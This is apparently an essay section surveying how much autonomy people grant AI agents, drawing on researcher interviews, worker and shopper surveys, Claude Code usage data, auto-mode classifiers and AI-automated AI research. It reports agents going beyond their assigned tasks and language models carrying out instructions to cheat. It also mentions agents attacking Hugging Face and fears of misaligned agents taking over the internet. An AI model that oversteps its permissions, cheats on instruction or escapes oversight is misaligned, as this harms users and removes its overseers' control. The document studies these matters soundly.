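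AI researchers face a different version of the decision, because an agent that does AI research could help train its successor, the deepest of the three levels of self-modification. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) asked 182 researchers for interviews about this prospect, and 25 agreed. The interviews took place in August and September 2025 and lasted 40 to 60 minutes each. Seven of the 25 worked at the companies building the most advanced models, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and the other five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits.

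The interviews covered how AI might speed up AI research, whether companies would release such systems or keep them for themselves, what risks would follow and what governments should do. Seventeen participants described a similar path in which AI first speeds up programmers, then handles parts of the research under human direction, and finally runs whole research cycles. One professor said that at that last stage companies "will try to remove the humans, by all means", because the humans will be the slowest part. A scientist at one of the leading companies expected human time to stop being a constraint once models could judge their own answers well enough. Both comments match Branwen's argument about delay.

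Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only five didn't, so the twenty must include at least two of the seven people employed at the leading companies. Those companies were pursuing this automation anyway, and Field and colleagues note that OpenAI's chief scientist had described plans for automated researchers. Working there is compatible with seeing the risk, since employees don't set company strategy and some may believe that others would do the same work less carefully. A company can therefore grant an agent more autonomy while some of its own researchers fear the result.

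Of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer about who would get to use such systems, half expected companies to keep them internal and a fifth expected public release. The paper's abstract gives a higher figure for what looks like the same expectation of internal use, 17 of all 25, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. Twelve participants mentioned protecting a lead over competitors as a reason for secrecy. Ten mentioned scarce compute, which a company might prefer to use for its own research rather than for customers. But ten thought the need for revenue and investment would push companies to release the systems.

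These are forecasts of what companies will do, and nobody asked the researchers how much freedom they would give an agent in their own work. The sample also leans towards people who had already thought about the subject. Seven came from searches for papers on topics such as recursive self-improvement, eight from related workshops and ten through referrals and personal contacts. Field developed the themes alone, and Anthropic's model Claude sorted participants' positions for the charts. The exact counts are therefore less reliable than the reasons people gave.

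Participants disagreed about whether governments should set "red lines", limits that would trigger a strong response if an AI company crossed them. Some doubted that anyone could define self-improvement precisely enough or verify that companies were complying. Five clearly preferred transparency, such as compulsory reports on how far a company has automated its research. Companies could then still give AI agents autonomy, but outsiders would know about it.

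### Workers mostly want a partner

Most people who will work alongside agents don't build them or research AI. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,500 US workers in 104 occupations between January and May 2025. The workers rated tasks from their own jobs, 844 in all, and 52 AI experts rated AI's ability to do the same tasks.

Workers rated how much they would want an AI system to do a task for them if it could do the task completely, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("entirely"). The average rating was above the midpoint for 46.1% of tasks but reached 4 ("a lot") for only about 7%. The most common reason for wanting automation was to free up time for more valuable work, which workers gave in 69% of the favourable ratings. Saving labour was also a motive in the blockchain interviews, but this sample is much broader.

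Shao and colleagues also asked about human involvement, using a five-level scale from H1, where the agent handles the task alone, to H5, where it can't function without continuous human involvement. H3, an equal partnership, was the most common choice in 47 of the 104 occupations. Workers and experts chose the same level for 26.9% of tasks. Workers wanted more human involvement than experts thought necessary for 47.5% of tasks, and less for the remaining quarter.

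Shao and colleagues describe these answers as the level workers desire, but the survey asked how much collaboration "would be needed to complete this task effectively". A worker who thinks agents make too many mistakes would choose a high level even if she would like to hand the task over. In a recorded part of the survey, 28% of workers expressed fears or negative feelings about using AI in their daily work. Of those, 45% doubted that AI was accurate, capable or reliable, and 23% feared for their jobs. If reliability is the main obstacle, workers' preferences could change quickly as agents improve. Agents are already far more capable than they were in early 2025, when the survey was done.

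Some of the reluctance has little to do with reliability. In arts, design and media, workers favoured automation for only 17.1% of tasks, and several said they wanted help with the tedious parts of their workflow but not with creating content. Across all occupations, workers were less keen to automate tasks they enjoyed.

The people building agents don't seem to be following these wishes closely. Shao and colleagues used a language model to match start-ups backed by the investor Y Combinator to the tasks in the survey. About 41% of the matches were to tasks that workers had relatively little desire to automate. The start-ups concentrated on software and business analysis. The ten occupations whose workers most wanted automation accounted for just 1.26% of use of Anthropic's Claude chatbot in a sample from the winter of 2024–25. This is weaker evidence of a mismatch than the start-up figure,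 because small occupations would account for little use however much their workers wanted automation. The start-up figure has a limitation too, since employers buy much of this software and may not want what their workers want.

### Whether people would let an agent spend their money

Surveys of shoppers cover a more specific permission, letting an agent spend money. Forrester's *Consumers Aren’t Ready To Delegate Payments To AI Agents* summarises the usual finding that many people would let an agent recommend and compare products, and some would let it fill a shopping basket, but they want to make the payment themselves.

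Survey results vary widely. Gartner (2026), a research company, surveyed 322 US consumers and found little willingness to let AI make the decision to buy. An Ipsos poll of 1,500 US adults, reported by Practical Ecommerce, found a large difference between generations. The trade magazine Chain Store Age covers surveys by the payment company Visa and the consultancy Accenture in separate articles. ConsumerAffairs (2026) reports a far more favourable result from Croud, a marketing agency.

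| Survey | What people would allow | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Accenture | An agent shops by itself and completes the purchase | 9% |
| Gartner | AI makes the purchase decision, in the product categories where people were most willing | 11% |
| Ipsos | An agent chooses and buys a product without approval | 27% of Gen Z, 4% of Gen X and younger Boomers |
| Visa | AI spends money without limits | 27% |
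| Visa | AI completes a purchase | 38% |
| Croud | AI buys something without approval of that transaction | 69% |

The figures vary partly because the surveys asked different questions. Someone who would let an agent reorder dishwasher tablets but buy nothing else could agree with Croud's statement but not with the one about spending without limits. Gartner's 11% is the highest figure for any single category, so the share of people who would accept AI decisions in at least one category could be larger.

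Differences in wording probably can't fully explain why the surveys disagree. In Visa's survey, six in ten people would not let AI spend any amount without approval, so at most 40% would. Croud's figure for nearly the same thing is 69%. Visa's (2026) report on digital shopping found that fewer than four in ten consumers would give an agent their saved payment details, but that most would let agents buy things for them with the right safeguards. Several of these companies also have a commercial interest in AI shopping. The safest reading is that few people want to give an agent unlimited spending power, and that many more might accept small purchases under limits they set.

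These answers describe imagined agents, but people who already use agents for work seem to make finer distinctions. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview and survey study of software practitioners, found that they decided what to permit based on the action's scope and risk, the task and the environment. They also cared whether they could undo an action and work out afterwards what had happened. How closely they watched an agent depended on how much they trusted it, how much time they had and how tired they were, so tired or rushed users may give an agent more freedom than they otherwise would.

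One way to reduce this problem is to settle permissions before the agent starts. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) set up an experiment with three arrangements: a person approves every action, a model reviews actions and passes some to the person, or the person writes four standing rules in advance. The model reviewed 18 actions from a simulated day. It allowed eight and flagged ten for the person, including all seven that went beyond the assigned task. A person in that arrangement would see ten prompts instead of 18 and could still refuse any of the seven. Rules written in advance would also be better evidence than a click on a prompt that people granted permission deliberately, provided they understand how much their rules allow.

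### Vague goals and responsibility

Experiments can reveal motives that people would rather not admit in an interview. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (*Nature*, 2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues tested whether people cheat more when they can have a machine do it for them. Participants privately saw the results of ten die rolls and reported each one, earning one cent per point reported, so they could earn more by lying.

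In the first study, researchers randomly assigned 597 people to report the rolls themselves or to delegate the reports to a machine in one of three ways. Some wrote explicit rules for what the machine should report for each roll. Others picked one of three sets of example reports to train it on: honest, partly dishonest, or always six. The last group set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". A second study, with 801 people, let those in the delegation groups choose between delegating and reporting for themselves. The results were very similar:

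| How people reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported themselves | About 95% |
| Wrote explicit rules | About 75% |
| Chose training examples | About 50% |
| Set a goal on the dial | About 15% |

Köbis and colleagues say this is because most people don't like to think of themselves as liars. Someone who writes "if the die shows 2, report 6" has plainly ordered a lie. Someone who turns a dial towards profit can get the same money with less guilt, because she can tell herself that the machine chose the method.

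Part of the effect may also have arisen because the dial and the training examples showed people dishonest options, while those who wrote rules had to think of cheating themselves. Some participants may have taken the word "profit" on the dial as a hint about what the researchers wanted. Changing the labels didn't alter the result, but both versions mentioned profit. The stakes were also tiny, at most 60 cents for ten rolls, so people with more to lose might behave differently.

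The second study complicates the idea that people delegate to avoid responsibility. Köbis and colleagues had predicted that more people would delegate when they could use the dial or the examples, but about half delegated whichever method they had. People who delegated took advantage of the deniability, but there was no sign that they delegated to get it. In later studies, 74% of participants, including most of those who had cheated, said they would rather do the task themselves in future.

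Those later studies used ordinary written instructions. In the die-roll task, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and people asked no more of it from machines than from human agents. In a tax task, where undeclared income reduced a donation to the Red Cross, they asked for slightly more from machines. Human agents and machines differed more in how often they obeyed. Human agents carried out roughly 25% to 40% of the instructions that called for full cheating, even though refusing cost them money, while the language models carried out about 60% in the tax task and 95% in the die-roll task. The models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now old, and newer ones may refuse more often. Adding an explicit ban to the user's instructions reduced cheating the most.

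None of these machines was an agent with tools and a bank balance, but telling such an agent to "make as much money as you can" is more like setting the dial than writing a rule. The agent also has many more ways to carry out the instruction. The person who gives it can benefit from dishonest methods without choosing them.

The builders whom Hu and colleagues interviewed could benefit in a similar way from giving up control. The developer who thought his team was legally responsible believed this because the team had the power to keep the agent running. If he is right about the law, a builder who gives up that power might hope to escape the responsibility too. None of the builders quoted gave this as a reason for launching an agent, but few people would volunteer it in a recorded interview.

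## How much freedom users of coding agents allow

Coding agents offer the best evidence of what people allow in practice, because many people use them for real work and the software can record approvals, refusals and interruptions. Anthropic published the largest study of these records in February 2026. It sells Claude Code, the main agent studied, and benefits if readers conclude that people trust the agent with long tasks. But the study came before auto mode became the default, so its auto-approve figures reflect users' choices.

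### What Anthropic measured

The researchers analysed millions of interactions from Claude Code and from the interface that other companies use to build agents on Claude. The Claude Code data covered whole sessions, but the interface data covered only single actions, so the researchers could not tell how these fitted together. Because privacy rules prevented them from reading the records, they had Claude sort the records into categories.

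For Claude Code they reported three main measures:

- Full auto-approve. The rise from roughly 20% to over 40% of sessions, mentioned earlier, runs from users with fewer than 50 sessions' experience to those with 750.
- Interruptions. Users with around 10 sessions' experience interrupted Claude in 5% of turns, and more experienced users in around 9%.
- Length of turns. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts. The median stayed near 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat.

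Anthropic interprets the gradual rise in auto-approve use as steadily growing trust. That is probably part of the reason, but the figures cover only people who signed up after September 19, 2025. To reach 750 sessions by the time the study appeared, a user had to average about five a day. The most experienced group therefore consists of very heavy users, who may have wanted to give the agent more freedom from the start.

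In the records from other companies' agents, 73% of actions seemed to have a human involved in some way. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67% for highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic treats these figures as upper limits because Claude sometimes judged that a human was involved when none was. It attributes the difference between simple and complex tasks to the impracticality of approving every step when there are many, and to the possibility that experienced users bring the harder tasks.

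### Why people who approve less also interrupt more

Experienced users both auto-approve more and interrupt more than new users, which Anthropic attributes to a change in how they supervise. New users check each action before it happens and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let Claude work and step in when something goes wrong.

This makes sense, but more interruptions don't necessarily mean equally good supervision. Suppose a developer would object to something in 10 of every 100 turns. With prompts on, she refuses eight of these actions at the prompt and interrupts twice. With auto-approve on, interrupting is the only way to stop an action, and she notices seven of the ten. Her interruption rate has risen from 2% to 7%, but she now stops fewer unwanted actions. (These numbers are invented.)

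The published averages also don't show that the same people both auto-approve and interrupt. Some experienced users might auto-approve everything without watching, while others interrupt constantly. Anthropic adds that experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks.

Independent research also suggests that supervision varies. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found four kinds of oversight in interviews with 17 experienced developers: setting limits in advance, planning together with the agent, monitoring it live and reviewing its work afterwards. Of the 107 practitioners who answered questions about permissions in the survey for *Let the Agent Do It?*, 69.2% said they interrupt, redirect or stop agents, 52.3% said they check the result once the agent has finished, and 40.2% said they let it run with little active monitoring. People could choose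 several answers, so many of them presumably watch some tasks but not others.

Users also keep more control over what an agent does than over how it does it. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (Anthropic, 2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which commands to run. One prompt led to about five actions when the user seemed to be a novice at the task and about 12 when the user seemed to be an expert. Experts' instructions tended to be more precise, so a long uninterrupted run may mean that the user gave the agent good instructions at the start.

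Both Anthropic studies leave out non-interactive use of Claude Code, in which a program starts the agent and nobody is there to answer its questions. Anthropic says this use makes up a substantial share of activity. Agents are likely to have the most freedom in this kind of use, so the figures probably understate how much autonomy people allow overall.

### Whether agents could handle more freedom

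Anthropic claims that models could handle more autonomy than people give them, which it calls a "deployment overhang". It offers three pieces of evidence.

Anthropic compares the length of Claude Code's turns with test results from METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, and takes the gap as a sign that autonomy in practice lags behind ability. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete, half of the time, tasks that take a human nearly five hours, while even the 99.9th-percentile turn in Claude Code lasted only about 42 minutes. Anthropic acknowledges that the two numbers aren't directly comparable. The five hours are a human's working time, and an agent that works ten times as fast would finish the same task in 30 minutes, which the longest turns already exceed. The median turn of 45 seconds is no better as evidence, since it may only mean that most requests are small.

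The second piece of evidence comes from Anthropic's own staff. Between August and December 2025, Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. But the models and the product also improved during those months, and a better agent needs less correction. To show that people had been giving Claude less freedom than it could handle, Anthropic would need to give the same model more freedom and find that it does at least as well.

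The third piece of evidence is that the longest turns grew smoothly instead of jumping with each new model. This is the most persuasive of the three, because if turns lengthen while the model stays the same, users could have allowed longer turns earlier. It doesn't show that the longer turns went well, though. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, an analytics vendor's study of Claude Code at its client companies, also found a less smooth pattern, in which the longest turns spiked above 150 minutes soon after Claude Opus 4.7 appeared, then settled near 90 minutes.

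*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) provides another independent source, a public collection of almost 18,000 coding sessions from open-source developers who chose to publish their logs. About 69% of the data comes from Claude Code.

| Source | People studied | 99.9th-percentile turn | Share of turns interrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Code users in general | Over 45 minutes at its peak | 5% to 9%, rising with experience |
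| Baumann and colleagues | Open-source developers who published their logs | Almost an hour | 4.5% |
| Jellyfish Research | Staff at client companies | 94 minutes | Not separable from other messages |

The three sources agree that very long turns are rare, but length is a poor measure of autonomy. In a small sample of its longest turns, Jellyfish Research found one agent that ran for over three hours because it was waiting for automated tests, and another that merely checked something every ten minutes. In 83% of the longest turns, a human was active for at most 30% of the time, compared with 9% of ordinary turns. Much of that difference arises because a minute of typing takes up a smaller share of a longer turn.

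Baumann and colleagues also give a reason to doubt that the overhang is large. Users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure in 45.7% of turns, and only 59.4% of the code that agents produced ended up in users' commits. Agents were still useful, since a language model rated most sessions as largely successful, but users had good reason to check in often.

The sources differ on how often agents limit their own autonomy by stopping to ask. Anthropic found that Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more often than people interrupt it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Baumann and colleagues found that agents rarely stop to ask. Part of the difference may come from what each counted as asking, since 35% of the stops Anthropic counted were Claude offering a choice between approaches. If agents seldom ask when they are unsure, people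 who stop approving each action need to watch more closely.

To settle whether there is an overhang, researchers would need to give one model the same tasks with and without approvals, assigned at random, and count both the successes and the damage. Even then, the right amount of freedom would depend on how much harm a failure would do, so an agent that succeeds nine times in ten could safely work alone on a throwaway prototype but not on a payroll system.

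### Approval fatigue

People who see many permission prompts gradually stop paying attention to them, which Anthropic and others call approval fatigue. In its earlier account of how it built auto mode, Anthropic reported that users accept 93% of prompts, compared with 97% in its August post.

An approval rate this high doesn't prove fatigue by itself. If 97 of every 100 prompts concern harmless commands, a careful reviewer will approve 97 of them, almost as many as someone who approves all 100 without reading. The 39% rejection rate for plans is also ambiguous, because people may reject a plan just to adjust it, which they rarely need to do with a single command.

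The trial with paid testers provides better evidence. According to Anthropic, testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue would produce this pattern, though Anthropic doesn't say whether the timing of the dangerous command was randomized, so the testers who saw it late may have differed from the others.

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, 47.7% of practitioners said they read approval requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and people tend to understate their carelessness. One interviewee with three hours left to deliver his work said, "I'm not going to read anything." The study concludes that repeated approval may reflect habit or a deadline, so software shouldn't treat it as a lasting preference.

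People tired of the prompts also remove them altogether. In Anthropic's August data, 25% of interactive sessions started in the mode that bypasses permission checks, and 62% of users had used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. People chose these settings deliberately but, as with the broad rules for Python, they may have done so only to stop the interruptions.

Of the practitioners surveyed for *Let the Agent Do It?*, 61.7% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 56.1% said the same of full administrator rights. About 82% were more willing to grant permission when the agent worked in an isolated environment. But someone who bypasses permission prompts on an ordinary laptop may be giving the agent access to every file they can open, including files they say they would never share.

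### When the vendor sets the default

Anthropic built auto mode to reduce approval fatigue. It released a preview in March 2026, opened the mode to all users on July 10, and made it the default on three plans five weeks later. File reads and edits inside the project go ahead without a check. A classifier checks most other actions using the user's messages and the agent's commands. It doesn't see the agent's explanations, so they can't influence its decision. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

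Auto mode gives an agent more freedom if its user previously approved each action, but less if it previously ran with no checks. Gusto, one of the customers that Anthropic describes, adopted auto mode as a restriction, because permission fatigue was pushing its engineers towards bypassing checks entirely.

Auto mode may also be safer than approval by a tired human. In the trial with paid testers, it blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, far more than the testers did, though those commands were deliberately obvious. In the earlier account, Anthropic tested the classifier on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than its user wanted, and the classifier missed 17% of them. Often it detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had consented to. Anthropic said then that someone who carefully reviews every action would arguably be worse off with auto mode, and that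 it shouldn't replace careful review of high-stakes systems.

Leaving auto mode on shows little about what a user wants, but changing modes shows more. A user who moves from auto mode to bypass has deliberately given the agent more freedom, and one who returns to manual approval has chosen to give it less. Users who had already set their own default might see a one-time question about switching. Agreeing to switch is also a choice, but it is weaker evidence of what they want because it may be another reflexive click.

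Sometimes the person who grants the autonomy isn't the one using the agent. Garner Health, another customer, used central settings to make auto mode the default in Claude Code for all 550 employees. The company chose this deliberately, but an employee using the default may not have made any choice about it.

Anthropic could estimate how much the default matters by comparing auto mode use across plans. In August it left auto mode as an opt-in for Enterprise customers, and its October update still described the Enterprise default as a future change. If far more people used auto mode on the plans where it was the default, the difference would roughly show how many used it only because it was the default. The estimate would be rough because large companies have stricter rules than individual subscribers. The share of users who switch back to manual approval would also be useful, but Anthropic's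 announcement couldn't include it because it was written a week before the change.

For other vendors, outsiders have mostly product descriptions. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) records 45 facts about each of 30 widely used agents, including their level of autonomy, which actions need approval and whether there is an emergency stop. It includes only agents that reach at least the second level of the five-level scale from operator to observer. At that level, user and agent plan and carry out the work together. The index therefore can't show how common less autonomous products are.

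The inventory by Staufer and colleagues also describes the most capable version that a customer could readily set up, which may be quite different from what customers use. They found no public information for 135 of 240 safety-related entries. An inventory like this shows what freedom vendors offer, but records like Anthropic's are needed to see how much people accept, and few vendors publish them.

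### Whether auto mode gets more work done

Anthropic promotes auto mode by arguing that people waste time when they wait for permission prompts. In *Running auto mode in production*, published on the company's site, Vorwerck (2026) writes that human review becomes the bottleneck once sessions last for hours or run in parallel. Branwen makes the same argument about delay, though here it is part of a vendor's marketing. As evidence of the benefit, Anthropic reports that among Team and Enterprise adopters, "auto mode users ship about 25% more PRs" (pull requests, or sets of code changes that developers propose to add to a project).

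Anthropic doesn't say whether the 25% is the difference between people who use auto mode and people who don't, or between the same people before and after they switched to it. Anthropic also gives no margin of error and doesn't mention adjusting for how productive the users already were.

Busy engineers have the most to gain from skipping permission prompts. In a hypothetical company, half of the engineers produce 11 pull requests a month and the other half produce seven. Three-quarters of the busy half turn on auto mode, but only a quarter of the others do. The auto mode users then average 10 pull requests, 25% more than the average of eight for everybody else, even if auto mode has no effect. This problem is common when people choose for themselves whether to use a tool.

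*Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) found this kind of self-selection at Microsoft. Engineers who had been creating at least two pull requests a week had 34% higher odds of trying GitHub's Copilot CLI, a coding agent, than those who had been creating none. They also had 31% higher odds of continuing to use it.

The Microsoft study used the output of engineers who never adopted Copilot CLI or Claude Code to predict how much the adopters would have produced without them. Adopters merged 24% more pull requests than predicted, with a plausible range of 14.5% to 33.7%. When the researchers repeated the analysis as if the rollout had happened three months earlier, it showed no effect, as it should.

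Murphy-Hill and colleagues then compared each engineer's weeks with and without the tools. Engineers merged 11.4% more pull requests in weeks when they used Claude Code at all, and 24.9% more in weeks when they used Copilot CLI. The researchers don't claim that this comparison shows the tools caused the increase, because people may use agents most in weeks when their work is easy. They also disclose that they work for Microsoft, which owns GitHub.

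Microsoft's 24% is for adopting a command-line agent at all, and the study didn't examine how often engineers approved the agent's actions. It therefore doesn't confirm Anthropic's 25%, which is for using auto mode among people who already have the agent. A company could test the effect of auto mode by turning it on for a random half of its engineers.

The number of merged pull requests is also an imperfect measure of useful work, because splitting the same change into smaller pieces raises the count. It also leaves out the work of fixing any security vulnerabilities in the code later. Baumann and colleagues found that when agents wrote at least 99% of the committed code, it introduced about 3.8 times as many vulnerabilities per line as code that people wrote themselves. They didn't compare approval settings, so this doesn't show that auto mode makes code less safe.

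## AI companies that hand AI research to AI

An agent that writes code at an AI company may be helping to build its own successor, which is the deepest of the three levels of self-modification. It might write the software that trains a new model, run experiments on training methods, or look for faults in the new model. People in the industry call this recursive self-improvement (RSI), because a better model can help build a still better one. In full RSI, a model would design and build its successor with no human involvement. OpenAI and Anthropic say they haven't reached full RSI, but both have published figures showing that agents do a large and growing share of their research and engineering.

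### What the companies want

In autumn 2025, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company expected to have AI working at the level of a research intern by September 2026 and AI capable of more advanced research by March 2028, The Information reported. In *Research acceleration* (2026), published on September 6, OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, its AI had reached the intern level. OpenAI defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The goal for 2028 is an "automated AI researcher", which would still work under human supervision.

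Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that the company is delegating a growing share of AI development to AI because this speeds up its work. Anthropic describes this more as a trend than a goal, and thinks full recursive self-improvement is possible but not inevitable.

Individual researchers do much of this delegating themselves. At the start of 2026 the median researcher at OpenAI used coding agents only modestly. By mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 of model calls a day at customer prices, or more than $150,000 over 250 working days, though the calls presumably cost OpenAI less. The top tenth were using more than $7,000 a day. One Anthropic employee said they had not written any code themselves for about five months. These people mostly delegate to save labour, as other users of coding agents do, and their employers encourage it and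 pay for the compute.

The companies' official reasons are broader. OpenAI says automated research could make advanced AI cheaper, produce models that improve human welfare, and help solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably do what people intend. It also argues that an automated researcher could do safety research and help defend against dangerous agents. Anthropic mentions benefits for science and healthcare.

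One of Anthropic's experiments gives some support to the safety argument. The company gave agents an open problem, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The worst expected result was the weaker model's own performance, and the best was the stronger model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap between those two results in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, using about $18,000 of compute. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

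Safety research is a small part of what the agents do. In a sample week in July, safety work took up about 6% of the compute Anthropic used for AI research and development, and about 12% of the compute used for research led by AI, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*. Anthropic calls these figures conservative because it counted work as capability work if it helped safety and capability equally, The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports. Even so, a company that wanted automated research mainly for safety could have its newest models do little besides safety work. The safety argument, even if sincere, therefore doesn't explain most of the delegation.

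Competition explains more, although the companies present it as a reason not to stop rather than a reason to begin. In the June report, Anthropic wrote that a company that continued while others paused could take the lead. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejects a halt to AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), partly because, he argues, authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

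### How much the agents do

The most direct measure is Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, published in September 2026. It uses a scale from Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI. At AL0, the lowest level, AI has no part in the work. At AL3, AI collaborates and can do large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, the level at which Anthropic says Claude "leads", a person gives a broad instruction and supervises while AI does most of the task. An AL5 system would find a problem, decide what to do about it, and develop, test and deploy a solution without a human.

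By August, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D, up from less than 1% in February, and led or collaborated on more than 90%. None of the work reached AL5. Around 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on the company's main internal platform at any one time.

Anthropic built the index from internal records such as Slack messages, and says its own models did the rating. A model may judge another model's contribution too generously, or miss guidance that people gave in conversation and never wrote down. The company also has reasons to want both a high number, which makes its product look capable, and a low one, which makes the company look in control, so it isn't obvious which way the errors would go.

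The 26% can also include work that nobody would otherwise have done, so it doesn't mean that people gave up a quarter of their work. If a hypothetical company's staff do 100 tasks a month and agents start leading 35 additional ones, the agents lead 35 of 135 tasks, or 26%, while the staff do as much as before. Some of the work delegated at Anthropic is of this kind. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors a thousandfold, and the engineer overseeing it estimated that a person would have needed four years.

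Other published figures are larger but say less about who is in charge.

| Measure | Company | Figure | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of merged code that AI wrote | Anthropic | Over 80% in May 2026 | Engineers still direct and review it |
| Code merged per engineer per day | Anthropic | 8 times the 2024 level | It counts lines, and Anthropic says it almost certainly overstates the gain |
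| Output compared with having no AI | Anthropic | 4 times, the median estimate of 130 research staff | People tend to overestimate how much AI helps them |
| Agents' running time | OpenAI | 3.1 workdays for each human workday | An agent can run for hours without achieving much |

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, argue that the usual evidence, tests of what models can do, may not reflect how far companies have automated their research. They propose tracking other quantities, such as the share of research spending that goes to capital. They also want to know whether automation speeds up capabilities more than safety, and whether human oversight can keep up. The companies' figures are better evidence than test scores of how much research is automated, but counts of agents or lines of code can't show whether safety and oversight are keeping pace.

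### Where people are still needed

OpenAI's own data show that its agents still depend on people. Over six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. This fits the company's description of an intern, but it is a long way from working alone. Very little of the agents' output was high-level planning. OpenAI says people still set research priorities, judge which ideas to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

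At Anthropic, too, agents do best when a person has already set the goal. The company tests each new Claude model by having it make the code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. Anthropic warns that the gain depends on how inefficient the starting code is, so these results don't mean that real training runs would speed up as much.

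Choosing what to do next is harder for the models. Anthropic took 129 moments from real research sessions in which the researcher then took an unhelpful direction. It showed models only the earlier part of each session and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model or the human had made the better choice. It preferred Claude Opus 4.5's choice 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64%. But in 127 moments selected because the human's next step had been strong, it preferred the models' choices only about 20% of the time. The models seem better at avoiding researchers' mistakes than at matching their good decisions.

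People also limit the overall speed. Anthropic reports that human review of code has become a bottleneck, and cites Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about what happens when only part of a job gets faster. If agents make a fraction $f$ of the work $s$ times faster, then

$$\text{overall speed-up} = \frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}$$

For example, if agents make half of a researcher's work eight times faster, the whole job becomes only about 1.8 times faster. Even if the agents took no time at all, it would only be twice as fast. The remaining human work limits the speedup, as in Branwen's argument about delay, so companies have an incentive to automate the judgment as well as the coding.

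The law also helps explain why the large figures in the table can coexist with a modest effect on the pace of research. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes the fourfold gain that staff estimated in a survey. It guesses, with low confidence, that AI made the staff's labour about 1.55 times faster, or 1.75 times for research engineering alone, and that well-informed Anthropic employees would agree more with 1.5 than with four. Anthropic itself said the true gain was probably somewhat below the survey estimate.

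METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, an assessment of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, makes a similar complaint about survey evidence. It also says the report overlooks the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before automating it completely. If so, the absence of AL5 work offers only limited reassurance.

METR reported in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. This figure describes how fast the models improve, whereas Redwood's describes how fast people work. Progress depends on compute as well as labour, so one would normally expect METR's figure to be lower than Redwood's. It is higher, perhaps because Anthropic had better models by then or because both quantities are hard to estimate.

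### Warnings from the people doing it

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, Amodei (2026) called for companies to slow down. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI, a practice that "must be pursued very carefully, if at all". His other reason was the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. He feared that in six to 12 months an equally misaligned but more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet.

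Amodei proposed that independent evaluators work inside AI companies with access like an employee's. He also proposed that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and that governments seek a wider agreement that includes authoritarian states. He thought earlier calls for a pause had made little sense because the models of 2023 were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. Researchers can learn what can go wrong from today's models, so he believes an extra year or two would be useful.

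Employees of AI companies had already raised the subject in a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, the blogger thezvi describes the letter as a call to prepare for a possible slowdown, which is a weaker demand than slowing down now. Singh (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development* that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", and that the safety researcher Joe Benton had left two weeks earlier.

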